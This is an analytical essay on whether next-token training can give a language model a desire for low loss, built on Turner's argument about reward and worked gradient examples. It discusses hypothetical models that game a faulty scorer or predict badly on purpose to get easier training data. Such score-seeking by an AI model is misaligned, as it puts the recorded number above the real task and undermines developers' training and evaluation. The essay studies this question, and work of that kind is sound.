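# The credit-assignment argument that gradient descent cannot instill a desire for low loss

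## What the argument says and where it comes from

Developers train a language model by scoring its predictions of text and adjusting the model so that the score improves. The credit-assignment argument about loss, if it works, shows that even hard training of this kind is no reason to expect the model to want a good score. According to the argument, training strengthens whatever inside the model was already producing good predictions, and a concern for the score was never among those things. The argument comes from AI alignment, the field that studies what AI systems end up pursuing and whether it matches what their developers intended. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, made a similar argument about reward in 2022, and the version about loss takes most of its steps from his.

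### Prediction, loss and credit

A language model handles text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every position in a document, it gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training on next-token prediction compares those probabilities with the token that follows.

Given the words "She put the kettle on the", a model might assign a probability of 0.50 to "stove", 0.25 to "table" and 0.10 to "counter", with the remaining 0.15 spread over all other tokens. The usual score is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that occurred. If the document continues with "stove", the loss is −ln 0.50 = 0.693. If it continues with "counter", the loss is 2.303. A table in *how llms learn* (2026) lists a loss of 0.010 for a probability of 0.99 and 4.605 for a probability of 0.01. The loss approaches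 infinity as the probability falls toward zero.

Training reduces the average loss over all the tokens in the data. That average is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each token follows a given context. If "stove" comes next half the time, the best probability to assign it is 0.50, and assigning 0.99 would give a higher average loss. So in ordinary training, a model with a low loss is also a good model of the data.

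A network's predictions depend on its weights, which are adjustable numbers, often billions of them. Gradient descent changes every weight slightly in the direction that would most reduce the loss on the current examples. This requires a measure that responds to tiny changes in the weights. A textbook chapter from Manning explains that developers don't train directly on the share of correct answers because it jumps when an answer changes from wrong to right and gives no direction in between. Cross-entropy always gives a direction. *Gradient Dissent in Language Model Training and Saturation* splits the cross-entropy gradient into a part that raises the score of the correct token and a part that lowers the scores of the others.

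Training a large neural network requires determining which of its billions of weights should change, and by how much. This is a case of credit assignment, which Abram Demski defines in *The Credit Assignment Problem* (2019) as the problem of using feedback to improve a strategy that has many interacting pieces. A company with poor profits faces it when managers ask whether weak sales or high production costs are to blame. In a neural network, the standard solution is backpropagation, which starts from the loss and works backward through the layers, computing how a small change to each weight would have changed the loss.

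Demski also distinguishes learning to predict from learning to act. A predictor can get its gradients directly, because the true next word shows which way every probability should have moved. An agent learning to act sees only what followed the action it took, not what would have followed the alternatives. This difference matters when applying any conclusion about reward to loss.

### A test for wanting low loss

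In reinforcement learning, a system acts, some process returns a number called the reward, and an update changes how likely the system is to act that way again. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner uses the term "reward optimizer" for an agent that seeks reward for its own sake. Such an agent gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task unrewarded.

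The counterpart for prediction is a loss motive, a disposition to choose outputs because the model expects them to give low loss, even when other outputs would model the data better. The corresponding test offers a model a choice between a bad prediction with a low recorded loss and a good prediction with a high one. A model with a loss motive reliably chooses the bad prediction.

Ordinary training never offers that choice, so the case has to be imaginary. Suppose developers have finished training a model and frozen its weights. They run one last evaluation with a faulty scoring program, which checks every prediction against the word "banana", whatever the document contains. A notice at the top of the file describes the fault, and the model has picked up enough about machine learning from its training text to make sense of the notice. Then comes a weather report: "Heavy clouds will bring".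 A model that goes by the text gives "rain" a high probability and "banana" perhaps 0.0001, and the faulty program records a loss of 9.21. A model with a loss motive gives "banana" 0.99 and collects a loss of 0.010, although nobody has ever written that weather report. (The weights must stay frozen. With further updates against the "banana" labels, any network would learn to output "banana", motive or no motive.)

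A less artificial case appears in *Non-myopia stories* (2023), a post about how AI systems might come to care about outcomes beyond their current training episode. In this case, a language model's performance determines which documents it sees later. The model might lower its total loss by predicting badly at first, so that it gets easier documents afterward.

Behaviour in these cases is good evidence of a loss motive, but it isn't the motive itself. The word "because" in the definition makes it a claim about causes inside the model, and a model might write "banana" simply because it read the notice as an instruction. Turner's own definition is purely behavioural, so an agent can satisfy it without any internal representation of reward or process of searching for it.

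The phrase "wants low loss" is also ambiguous. In *Four usages of "loss" in AI* (2022), Turner accepts saying that a model is motivated by loss as shorthand, provided the writer makes clear which kind of loss minimization is meant. A model might care about the number that the scoring program records, or it might care about its predictions fitting the real text. In the faulty evaluation, a model that cares about fitting the real text writes "rain". Here, only caring about the recorded number counts as wanting low loss, and the argument is about whether gradient descent could produce that.

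### Turner's argument about reward

Turner's main example is a person who goes out for pizza with friends after work. The first bite triggers reward in the brain. Credit assignment then picks out the thoughts and decisions that led to the bite and makes them more likely in similar situations. Turner's examples of these thoughts are that an evening with friends will be fun, that the shop is nearby, that it is time to get out the wallet because the order is in, and that the slice is close enough to bite. None of them is about reward, so there is no thought about reward for credit assignment to strengthen.

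Now suppose the same person had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be. Credit assignment would strengthen that thought because it helped cause the bite, and after enough such meals the person would increasingly act for the sake of reward. Turner accepts this as a real path to reward optimization. He adds in a footnote that this person was also thinking about where the shop was, so the ordinary thoughts would be strengthened too. The outcome therefore depends on what the system was already computing when the reward came.

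Turner then replaces "reward" with a drier term, "cognition-updater", and describes an AI system whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts trash in a can. The button strengthens the computations about trash that the system's network has been running. Later the system learns what the button does. Turner sees no reason for it to press the button itself, because pressing would alter its own future dispositions, and nothing in its history has strengthened computations aimed at that. To readers who suspect that some early thought about reward might be reinforced, he asks why they don't worry equally that a system trained in a blue room will come to care about blue walls.

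Turner rejects the objection that training ought to yield systems that pursue reward because it selects systems for getting high reward. Evolution selected for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly success at passing on one's genes, but did not produce creatures that aim at genetic fitness. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that reliably accompanies it. If reward comes exactly when the agent reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favors agents that seek red objects as much as agents that seek reward. Sam Ringer reaches a similar view in *Models Don't "Get Reward"* (2022), where he compares reinforcement learning to asking a hundred dogs to sit and breeding only from those that do. This eventually produces a dog that sits on command, although no dog ever received a biscuit. The comparison refutes the idea that a model is given something it enjoys, but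 leaves open why the surviving dogs sit.

Turner credits conversations with Quintin Pope for the insight, and the two built a wider account on it. According to this account, called shard theory, training builds many context-dependent motives, or "shards", out of what it reinforced, rather than a single motive for the training score. The trash-collecting system would have a shard that becomes active around trash and steers toward a tidy room. If the system could foresee that pressing the button would make it stop caring about trash, this shard would also work against any later interest in the button. Turner has since become less attached to predicting which shards will form. He expects the most important AI systems to be language models with tools and supporting software, and doubts that the networks themselves will be agents.

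Turner's essay claimed only that reward would probably not be the main thing pursued by generally intelligent agents trained with reinforcement learning. He expected these agents to have some secondary, weaker values around reward, and wrote that he could not rule out agents that value it strongly.

In a note of September 2023, he also narrowed the essay's setting to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as PPO and REINFORCE. Policy-gradient methods make sampled actions more or less likely according to the reward that followed, and model-free ones do not work out the consequences of actions in advance. In the comments under *Non-myopia stories*, one participant took the note to mean that the argument fails for systems that plan with a model of their environment. Turner replied that only his analysis had been confined to the model-free case, and that the lesson applies more broadly. He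 did grant that a system optimizes reward if it gets most of its power from explicit search on an explicit reward criterion.

### From reward to loss

Next-token prediction is not a policy-gradient method, so the scope note does not cover it. Turner's only comment on the subject in the essay is that "a similar lesson applies to the updates provided by loss signals" and that these updates deform the agent's cognition into a new shape.

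The position of Turner's remark on loss limits what readers can infer from it. Turner had divided his thesis into two claims. The first is that trained agents will not primarily value their reward, and the second is that reward works by making local changes to a network and should not be read as a statement of what is good. He attached the remark to the second claim, having just said that the choice of algorithm might matter for the first.

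Turner makes similar points about loss elsewhere. *Four usages of "loss" in AI* says that its lessons apply to both loss and reward. It says an agent can internally care about optimizing a loss function, but that this caring would be separate from the loss computations that update the network. Turner also commented on "Simulators", a 2022 essay in which the pseudonymous writer janus describes language models as simulators of the processes that produce text. Another reader had referred to the prediction objective that these models optimize. Turner objected that the loss function optimizes the language model more than the language model optimizes the objective, and he expected the reader's wording to mislead people.

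These points rightly correct how people talk about loss, but none of them shows that a desire for low loss cannot arise. Nobody seems to have published a full argument that it can't, so the version below is reconstructed from the argument about reward and Turner's short remarks about loss.

1. A gradient update strengthens only computations that were already contributing to lower loss.
2. A loss motive has to work from a loss representation, meaning internal activity that carries information about the model's own past, present or expected loss. So training can strengthen such a motive only in a network that already has a loss representation.
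3. Even then, training will strengthen the motive only if acting on the loss representation improves the model's predictions.
4. In ordinary next-token training these conditions fail.
5. So ordinary next-token training does not produce a loss motive.

The kettle sentence shows why premises 3 and 4 are attractive. Some part of the network raised the probability of "stove" to 0.50, presumably using information about kettles, kitchens and the words "on the". Suppose another part estimated that the loss at this position would be around 0.7. Even if that estimate were accurate, it wouldn't help the model choose between "stove" and "table". The model also couldn't use it to make the text easier to predict, because the documents in ordinary training are fixed beforehand.

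Premise 1 is a stronger claim than it first seems. In a footnote to *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner describes it as a claim about how updates depend on a network's existing weights, and says he thinks it is easier to update along lines that already exist. His example is someone who already runs from wolves, meets a bear, and from one fright learns to run from large furry animals in general. "Easier" is much weaker than "only", and in November 2022 Turner withdrew the claim that, for policy gradients in general, reward reinforces the computations that came before it. Demski's contrast between predicting and acting raises a further difficulty. The diner in the pizza example gets feedback only on what the diner did, whereas the loss gives a direction for every token in the vocabulary, including tokens to which the model had given almost no probability. Anyone who wants to apply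 premise 1 to loss therefore has to establish it from the mathematics of that update rather than from the pizza example.

Premise 2 depends on the word "because" in the definition. If a loss motive were only a pattern of choices, which is how Turner conceives of a reward optimizer, a network might have one without representing loss.

### "Cannot" and "no particular reason to expect"

The strong version of the conclusion is that gradient descent on prediction cannot instill a loss motive. This requires the premises to hold for every network and every body of training text, so a single case in which a loss representation improves predictions is enough to defeat it. The weak version is that there is no particular reason to expect a loss motive. It allows for exceptions as long as they are unusual, and it means that anyone who predicts such a motive must explain how it would form.

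Turner's argument about reward supports a weak conclusion. He wrote that reward can be an agent's optimization target, but that he knew of no tight mechanistic story in which AI systems end up primarily optimizing a reward signal, and that he would love to hear one.

How useful the weak conclusion is depends on its purpose. A commenter on *Four usages of "loss" in AI*, explaining the Alignment Research Center's (ARC) approach, found it clearly plausible that gradient descent would produce a system that reasons explicitly about how to achieve a low loss, and equally plausible that it would produce one with essentially no goals. ARC wanted methods that are safe in either case. Showing that a desire for low loss is not the default doesn't help with that project, which would need the stronger conclusion that gradient descent cannot instill such a desire.

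The weak conclusion is also open to doubt when an agent trains on a wide range of tasks, an objection Turner raised himself in the case of reward. A computation about mazes earns credit only on mazes, while a computation about reward might earn credit on every task. Turner answered that such training selects just as strongly for agents that simply do the tasks. That is a fair answer, but few training programs are as broad as the text used to train a language model. The blue wall is also a poor comparison here, because the wall's color has nothing to do with success at the next task, whereas a model's loss measures its success at every task it trains on. A computation that tracked loss could therefore in principle be useful almost anywhere, provided that knowing about its own errors ever helps a model predict the next word.

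## What one gradient update does to a network

Premise 1 of the argument is that a gradient update strengthens only computations that were already contributing to lower loss. As stated, the premise is false, which can be checked by working through one update by hand. An update can strengthen a path through the network that has never affected a prediction, or weaken a path that the predictions depend on. The true claim about updates is weaker, so the rest of the argument must prove more.

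### The gradient at a single weight

A neural network consists of units, each holding a number called its activity. A unit adds up the activities of the units that feed it, each multiplied by the weight on the connection, and usually passes the sum through some simple function. Take the weight on the connection from unit A to unit B. If that weight rises by a tiny amount, B's total input rises by the same amount times A's activity. The loss then changes in proportion, at a rate written δ (delta), which is the change in loss per unit of change in B's input. So:

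gradient at the weight = (activity of A) × (δ of B)

Gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of this gradient from the weight. The multiple is the learning rate.

At the output, δ comes directly from the loss. For a unit in the middle of the network, backpropagation sums the δs of the units it feeds into, each multiplied by the connecting weight, and multiplies the total by the slope of the unit's own function. If all of a unit's outgoing weights are zero, its δ is zero. *Gradient Dissent in Language Model Training and Saturation* gives the same rule for the last layer of a language model, where the gradient is the network's final internal activity times the error in each token's score. The chain rule then carries that error back to all the other weights.

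The formula multiplies A's activity, the signal that arrived at the connection, by δ, which gives the direction in which B's input should have moved. Neither factor measures whether the connection helped. The weight's current value is not part of the product, so a weight of zero can have a large gradient.

### A path that contributes nothing

Consider a network with one input x, one hidden unit and one output. The hidden unit multiplies x by a weight w, and the output unit multiplies the result by a weight v, so the output is v·w·x. Let x and the target both be 1, and let the loss be half the squared difference between the output and the target.

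The weights start at w = 0.5 and v = 0, so the output is 0 and the loss is 0.5. Deleting the path would leave the output at 0, so by any ordinary standard the path contributes nothing. The gradient for v is the hidden unit's activity times the output error, which is 0.5 × (0 − 1) = −0.5. The gradient for w is zero because backpropagation multiplies the error by v, which is 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, the update raises v to 0.05 and leaves w unchanged, which strengthens a path that had contributed nothing. The output is now 0.025 and the loss is 0.475.

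If both weights start at zero, the hidden unit outputs zero, so v gets no gradient. Because v is zero, no error passes back to w either. The update changes neither weight, even though setting both to 1 would give a perfect answer. This is the only starting point with nonzero error where neither weight changes.

With other starting points, contributing and being strengthened differ in other ways. The table's last two columns give the direction of the update, before the learning rate scales down its size.

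| v | w | Output | Loss | Loss without the path | Push on v | Push on w |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.2 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.605 | 0.5 | +0.55 | −0.22 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.125 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.75 |

With v at −0.2, the path increases the network's loss. The update raises v, and further updates carry it past zero, after which the path reduces the loss. With both weights at 1, the path alone brings the output to the target, so there is no error and the update changes neither weight. With v at 1.5, the loss is still much lower than it would be without the path, but the update shrinks both weights because the output overshoots the target.

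Updates are driven by the residual error, which is the error that the network's present computations have not removed. They do not strengthen a path for having been useful in the past. A two-weight network proves only that premise 1 is not true in general, but the strong version of the argument depends on premise 1 being true in general, and the same product of activity and error sets the gradient at every weight in a large network.

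### The push on the output scores

A language model outputs one score for each token in its vocabulary. To get probabilities, it raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, Z. The cross-entropy loss is ln Z minus the true token's score.

As the score of any token j rises, ln Z grows at a rate of exp(score of j)/Z, which is the probability of j. The loss also subtracts the true token's score, which adds −1 to the gradient for that token. The gradient of the loss with respect to a token's score is therefore the token's probability for every wrong token, and the probability minus 1 for the true one.

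Suppose a model with a vocabulary of three words is given "The vet examined the" and assigns probabilities of 0.7 to "dog", 0.2 to "cat" and 0.1 to "parrot". The document continues with "parrot". The gradient of the loss with respect to the three scores is (0.7, 0.2, −0.9), so descent pushes the scores in proportion to (−0.7, −0.2, +0.9), with the largest push on the word that had the lowest probability. If the scores move by a tenth of those amounts, the probability of "parrot" rises from 0.100 to 0.114, the probability of "dog" falls from 0.700 to 0.681, and the loss falls from 2.303 to 2.170.

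This update lowers the score of the model's preferred answer, "dog", and lowers it more the more confident the model was. An update that strengthened whatever the model had been doing would have raised that score. These numbers are also the errors that backpropagation sends into the rest of the network. The update changes the connection from each active unit to the "parrot" score in proportion to the unit's activity, even if that connection had never helped the model predict "parrot".

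### Paying for the right word

The same model can also learn by reinforcement. It picks a word at random according to its probabilities, and a trainer gives a reward of 1 if the word is "parrot" and 0 otherwise. *Proof for Don’t Let the Past Distract You*, part of OpenAI's teaching material on policy gradients, gives the update as an average over sampled behaviour. Each term is the gradient of the logarithm of the chosen action's probability, multiplied by the reward.

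For a single choice of word, the gradient of that logarithm is 1 minus the word's probability for the chosen word, and the negative of the word's probability for every other word. So when the model picks "parrot", it gets exactly the step that prediction would have given. When it picks any other word, the reward is 0, so the step is 0 too.

| Step on the scores | dog | cat | parrot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
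| Prediction, every time | −0.70 | −0.20 | +0.90 |
| Reward, when the model picks "parrot" (1 time in 10) | −0.70 | −0.20 | +0.90 |
| Reward, when it picks another word (9 times in 10) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward, on average | −0.07 | −0.02 | +0.09 |

The average step under reward points the same way as the step under prediction but is ten times smaller. The factor is 1 divided by the probability of the right word, here 0.1, so it grows without limit as that probability falls. *Gradient Dissent* reports that in the Pythia family of language models, the loss on the rarest tokens settled at around 16, which corresponds to a probability of about one in ten million. Whenever such a token appears in the text, training on prediction pushes its score up with a strength of nearly 1, the maximum. A model learning from reward would have to pick the token first, which at that probability takes about ten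 million tries on average.

(A full push is no guarantee of learning. The loss on those rare tokens rose early in training and stayed high. At every position where a token is absent, its score gets a small push downward, and a rare token is absent almost everywhere.)

Practical policy-gradient methods often subtract a baseline from the reward, such as the average reward so far, which means that a failed attempt also produces a step. The baseline doesn't change the average step. OpenAI's proof uses a lemma that the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over the model's own choices, so a constant subtracted from every reward cancels out. It does change individual steps. Suppose the baseline is 0.1 and the model picks "dog" and gets no reward. The step is (−0.03, +0.02, +0.01). "Dog" loses some score, and "cat" gains twice as much as "parrot" because the model already gave it twice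 the probability. The missing reward shows that "dog" was wrong but not which other word was right, so the model's existing probabilities determine how much each of the other scores rises.

Demski draws this contrast between predicting and acting. It is why "strengthens what was done" describes reinforcement learning much better than prediction. With a reward of 1 or 0, an update can directly strengthen only the action the model took.

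Even in reinforcement learning, a rewarded action becomes more likely, but the update formula doesn't show that the computations that led to the action become stronger. Once the model has picked "parrot" and been rewarded, the weights inside the network change by exactly the same amounts as if it had been trained to predict "parrot". In both cases, a connection from an active unit to the "parrot" score grows even if its weight was zero and it contributed nothing to the choice.

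### The correction of November 2022

The first version of Turner's essay made that further "cannot" claim about reward. It said that reinforcement-learning agents that don't think about reward before getting it will not become reward optimizers, because there will be no computations about reward for credit assignment to reinforce.

On 15 November 2022, Turner withdrew the claim that reward reinforces antecedent computations in policy-gradient methods, writing in an edit note to *Reward is not the optimization target* that this is "not true in general". The essay now describes reward as making certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations. Turner also replaced the sentence about agents that don't think about reward. In the new version, Turner allows that a person might have one pattern of activity that predicts pizza will be rewarding and another that moves the arm, and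 that credit assignment might join them into a new motive. Turner describes this as only one possible way the person could develop, and maintains that the most direct route to reward optimization still starts from decisions that reward already motivates.

Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, prompted the change with an objection in the comments. He understood the essay's argument to be that gradient descent is greedy and local, so an agent that isn't thinking about its reward will never learn a policy that depends on thinking about it. He asked why, on that reasoning, Turner wasn't surprised by GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. If GPT-3 began with statistical associations between words and wasn't yet thinking about what they meant, Christiano asked, how would gradient descent ever lead it to think about meaning?

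The objection is a good one because it applies the argument to a case whose outcome is known. Training turned a network of random weights into one that handles the meanings of words, at least well enough to answer questions about them. Gradient descent could not have done this if it could strengthen only what was already there and helping.

Each weight changes in proportion to the product of activity and error, which partly explains how a network can start learning what a word means without any prior thought about its meaning. Suppose a new model reads "She rowed to the bank and tied up the", and the next word is "boat". Because of its random starting weights, some unit is slightly more active after words about water than after words about money. The unit doesn't yet help predict anything, but the update strengthens its connection to "boat" in proportion to its slight activity. Errors about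 "boat" then travel back through that connection and adjust the weights leading into the unit, so it can come to respond more sharply to water. Anything that could be called understanding "bank" takes a great many more updates.

Turner replied that he had already said in a footnote that credit assignment does more than reshuffle existing thoughts, since gradient descent turns networks with random weights into image classifiers. He added in the footnote that these refinements are local and depend on which weights the network's activity flowed through. He also admitted that someone who had read only the essay might wonder why he believed gradient descent could train anything at all.

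A second reply uses the example of an agent in a maze. Training reinforces the agent for moving right when the exit is on the right, but not when a wall is there. A computation that produces this behaviour has to distinguish exits from walls, so Turner expects the agent to develop features that describe the maze's layout. He sees no similar reason for it to develop features that track where the computer stores the reward.

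This is a sensible prediction, but it rests on a different argument from the one Christiano attacked. On this argument, features of the maze will develop because they would improve the agent's decisions, whether or not the agent has them yet, while features that track the reward will not develop because they would improve nothing. It doesn't matter that the agent wasn't already thinking about reward. The argument about loss would then depend on premise 3 instead of premise 1. Premise 3 is that training strengthens a loss motive only if acting on information about loss improves the predictions.

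Turner then conceded the point that matters most for language models. He wrote that GPT-3 is a somewhat different example, because supervised learning (training against known correct answers, as in next-token prediction) "provides exact gradients towards the desired output, unlike RL". He thought Christiano could equally have asked how reinforcement learning ever teaches an agent anything. When he later announced the edit, he said his focus on reinforcing antecedent computations was probably often about right, but "imprecise/wrong for reasons like this".

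The essay's argument about the trash-collecting system still depends on the idea he withdrew in his edit. Its conclusion may still be likely, because the system's experience up to then has been with trash, but the mathematics of the update doesn't guarantee it.

Christiano's broader objection was that training should select policies that aim at reward, because they tend to outperform policies that aim at the task. Whether a similar argument holds for loss depends on what a model could do with an estimate of its own loss.

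### Why a predictor cannot avoid its examples

In the same exchange, Turner said that his claim was mostly about exploration and about agents that interfere with their own training. A system that learns by acting has some influence over what it learns from. In his example, an agent trained with a reward of 1 for reaching raspberries now faces a maze containing a blueberry, which gives a reward of 100. If the agent can foresee that getting the blueberry would make it seek blueberries and so lead to fewer raspberries, it can decide never to enter the maze.

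In the policy-gradient formula, the average update toward an action includes the probability of taking that action as a factor. If that probability is zero, a reward for the action adds nothing to the update, however large the reward is.

Other commenters doubted that such an agent would behave this way. One argued that an agent clever enough to foresee the update would also foresee the reward. This commenter was willing to bet that EfficientZero, a learning algorithm that plans ahead using a learned model of its environment, would go for the blueberry, but didn't report having run the test. Christiano thought incomplete exploration could plausibly lead an agent to value the task over the reward only if reward and task completion matched perfectly in practice, which he called an extremely strong condition.

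The exploration argument, even if it holds for agents, does not apply to a model that learns from a fixed body of text, because such a model doesn't choose its examples. If the next word is "parrot", the update pushes up the score for "parrot" in proportion to 1 minus the probability the model gave it, so the push is strongest when the model gave the word almost no probability. A bad answer also doesn't change what the model sees next, because in ordinary training the next prediction is based on the words of the document, not on the model's guess.

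The model can still influence its updates in one way. The gradient for a weight is multiplied by the output of the unit feeding it, so an example leaves the weight unchanged if that unit outputs zero on that example. In principle, part of a network could avoid being changed this way, but it then couldn't contribute to the prediction.

Christiano's extremely strong condition holds, or very nearly holds, in next-token training, because a low recorded loss and a good prediction of the text go together. A defender of the argument about loss therefore doesn't need the exploration point to explain why training doesn't favor the score over the text. But if training favors neither, that leaves open which of the two a model might come to care about, so it doesn't support the claim that gradient descent cannot instill a desire for low loss.

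### A version of premise 1 that holds

A gradient update moves each weight in the direction where a small change to it would have lowered the loss on the current examples. The size of the move depends on the activity reaching the weight and the existing connections from there to the output. Updates are therefore local and depend on existing weights, as Turner says. But their direction depends on what would have helped, whereas under premise 1 it depends on what did help.

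"Would have helped" here covers only small changes to the network's current weights. In the two-weight network with both weights at zero, a large change to both would have removed all of the error, but changing either one alone would not have reduced it, so the update is zero. Similarly, if an ability needs many new parts, each useless without all the others, the gradient does not help build it until some of those parts exist for other reasons. This is the sound idea behind premise 1, but it is an obstacle only to computations of which the network has no usable trace.

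Updates depend on the existing weights, which gives a precise meaning to Turner's view that it is easier to update a network along lines it already has. His footnote in *Reward is not the optimization target* quotes a passage on the neural tangent kernel, which measures how far an update on one input moves the network's output on another. In the two-weight network, with an input of 1 both times, the kernel is v² + w². At v = 0 and w = 0.5 it equals 0.25, and multiplying by an error of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1 gives the rise of 0.025 found earlier. With both weights at 1 it equals 2, so an established path responds eight times as fast to the same error. An advantage that large can matter a great deal when paths compete to remove the same error. The quoted passage also suggests that the kernel "seems to adapt" to the task during training, so that a network learns faster along dimensions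 like those it has already learned. This supports the claim that updates along existing lines are easier, but not the claim that a network can be updated only along those lines.

The corrected premise removes much of the reason to see premise 2 as a barrier in the case of loss. Training can make a network act on an estimate of its own loss even if the network doesn't already do so. If some unit carries information about loss, for whatever reason, a gradient update can change its connection to the output even when that connection is exactly zero.

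Whether that push lasts depends on its average over many examples. For a connection from a unit to a token's score, each push is the unit's activity times the error in that token's probability. In the kettle sentence, a unit might have an activity of 0.7 because it correctly estimates that the loss will be about 0.7. The model gives "stove" a probability of 0.50. When "stove" comes next, the unit's connection to "stove" gets a push of 0.7 × 0.5 = +0.35, and when another word comes next it gets −0.35. If "stove" follows half the time in sentences like this, the pushes cancel and the connection has no net change. If "stove" follows 60 percent of the time whenever the unit is this active, the average push is +0.07 and the connection grows.

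## How a computation that is almost absent can grow

A steady push makes a connection grow, but it may not grow far, because training runs end and other parts of the network may remove the error first. A defender of the credit-assignment argument could accept the mathematics of a single update and still hold that a computation that starts out almost absent will never become significant. This claim about speed and competition can be checked exactly for one simple kind of network.

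### One path on its own

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the learning equations for linear networks, whose units only add up weighted inputs. Take the two-weight network again, with an input of 1 and weights v and w, so that the output is v × w. Let s be the target. Suppose v and w are equal, and write u for their product, the strength of the path. If the steps are small, each weight grows at a rate equal to the other weight times the remaining error, s − u. The product therefore grows at (v² + w²)(s − u). Since v² and w² both equal u, this becomes:

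du/dt = 2u(s − u)

Here t is the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.01, one unit of t is a hundred updates.

With s = 1, a tiny path doubles in strength about every 0.35 units of t, however tiny it is. On a graph of u, almost nothing seems to happen for a while, then the path shoots up, then it levels off as the error runs out. If the path starts from a strength of u₀, its seed, it reaches half strength at t = ½ ln((1 − u₀)/u₀). That is about 2.3 for a seed of 0.01 and about 4.6 for a seed of 0.0001, so making the seed a hundred times weaker delays the path but doesn't stop it. Only a seed of exactly zero stays where it is, and Saxe and colleagues show that this resting point is unstable. (There is one oddity. If the two weights are exact opposites, such as 0.1 and −0.1, they shrink toward zero together, but the slightest imbalance lets the path escape.)

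A weak pattern in the data slows learning more than a small initial strength does. The learning time is roughly inversely proportional to s, so a path that can remove only a tenth as much error (s = 0.1) takes until t = 34.5 to grow from 0.0001 to half its final strength.

The cost of a weak seed also depends on how many weights the path runs through in a row. The same calculation for one, two and three equal weights, with s = 1, gives these times to half strength:

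| Weights in a row | From a seed of 0.01 | From a seed of 0.0001 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 3.8 | 20.7 |

With a single weight, the gradient doesn't depend on the weight's own size, so a small starting value barely delays learning. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) contrasts this smooth exponential learning in shallow networks with the S-shaped curve in deep ones. With three weights, the gradient on each is multiplied by the other two, so it is very small when all three are small. A seed of one in a million would take until t = 99 to grow, which is too late if training stops at t = 50. Depth doesn't always cause such a long delay, though. Saxe and colleagues found a special class of starting weights with which even very deep linear networks fall only a finite time behind shallow ones.

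They also compared their curves with simulations of a nonlinear network learning 32 patterns from seeds of one in a million. They found the curves a reasonable approximation, but caution that this probably depends on the task.

### Two paths with the same job

Now suppose two paths feed the same output, which is the sum of their strengths, u₁ + u₂. Relative to its own strength, each path grows at the same rate, 2(s − u₁ − u₂), so the ratio between them never changes. If they start at 0.01 and 0.0001, a ratio of 100 to 1, they are at 0.990 and 0.0099 when the output reaches the target, s = 1.

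The weak path has grown 99-fold by then, and it stops because no error is left to drive its growth. On its own, it would have reached 1 a little later. It is redundant, meaning it would remove only error that another computation already removes, and it keeps its initial disadvantage. If the strong path could bring the output only to 0.8 because it had incomplete information, the weak path would keep growing until it supplied the missing 0.2.

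Adding more weights in a row to each path widens the gap between the stronger path and the weaker one. With three weights in each path, the same two seeds end near 0.9998 and 0.0002, so the weak path has hardly moved. Theorists call this pattern "winner-takes-all". In *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023), temporarily handicapping one path early in training let the other learn more of the shared feature, and the effect grew as depth rose from 2 to 13.

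Something similar happens in small nonlinear networks. In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained networks on modular addition, addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock. Such a network can represent numbers as points on a circle, and many circles are possible, each stepping around at a different frequency. A randomly initialized network contains faint traces of all of them, and three to five usually survive training. The correlation between a circle's initial strength and its survival rate was 0.85. When the experimenters made one circle much stronger than the rest before training, it survived almost every time.

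Two of their results fit the toy calculation less neatly. When they gave two circles large seeds and cut all the others to almost nothing, the network sometimes revived one of the others in preference to the second-largest. The circles were also only partly redundant, since a network restricted to one circle could not do the task, and it took three to bring the loss near zero. Fewer than three circles therefore leave error that another circle can reduce, which may be why some of them revive, although Ding and colleagues don't explain the revivals.

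### What the optimizer changes

The fixed ratio of 100 to 1 comes from taking small steps in proportion to the gradient. Developers usually train language models with Adam, an optimizer that divides each weight's average recent gradient by that gradient's typical size. A weight with a small but consistent gradient can therefore move about as fast as one with a large gradient.

Moving every weight by the same amount at each update crudely approximates Adam. The strong path starts with two weights of 0.1 and the weak path with two weights of 0.01. All four weights rise together until the strengths of the two paths add up to the target, by which point each weight has risen by about 0.65. The strong path then has a strength of 0.75², or 0.56, and the weak one 0.66², or 0.44. These final strengths are nearly equal, whereas plain gradient descent from the same starting weights left them a hundredfold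 apart.

Real Adam would not always behave like this. If a connection's pushes point up on some examples and down on others, they cancel in the average and the connection barely moves. But some evidence suggests that the choice of optimizer changes what networks learn. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares Adam with gradient descent on two-layer networks that classify artificial clusters of points. The networks trained with gradient descent learned a straight boundary, while those trained with Adam learned a curved one closer to the best possible. The comparison does not show what happens when weight decay is added.

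Large gradient steps can also strengthen a weak path. A solution that uses only one path can be a sharp minimum, meaning that the loss curves steeply around it, and large steps overshoot such a minimum. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks* (Kim and Lee, 2026) shows that dividing the computation among several paths makes the minimum flatter when each path has more than two layers. With two paths of 20 layers and a target of 1, the sharpness falls from 20 to about 10.7. Gradient descent can settle only where the sharpness is below 2 divided by the learning rate, so any rate above 0.1 rules out the one-path solution. In the paper's simulations, one path still took the lead at first, as the theory for small steps predicts. The error then began to oscillate, which moved strength from the dominant path to the other. A three-layer nonlinear network behaved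 the same way. For paths of only two layers the flattening disappears, so large steps would not strengthen the weak path in the example with 0.990 and 0.0099.

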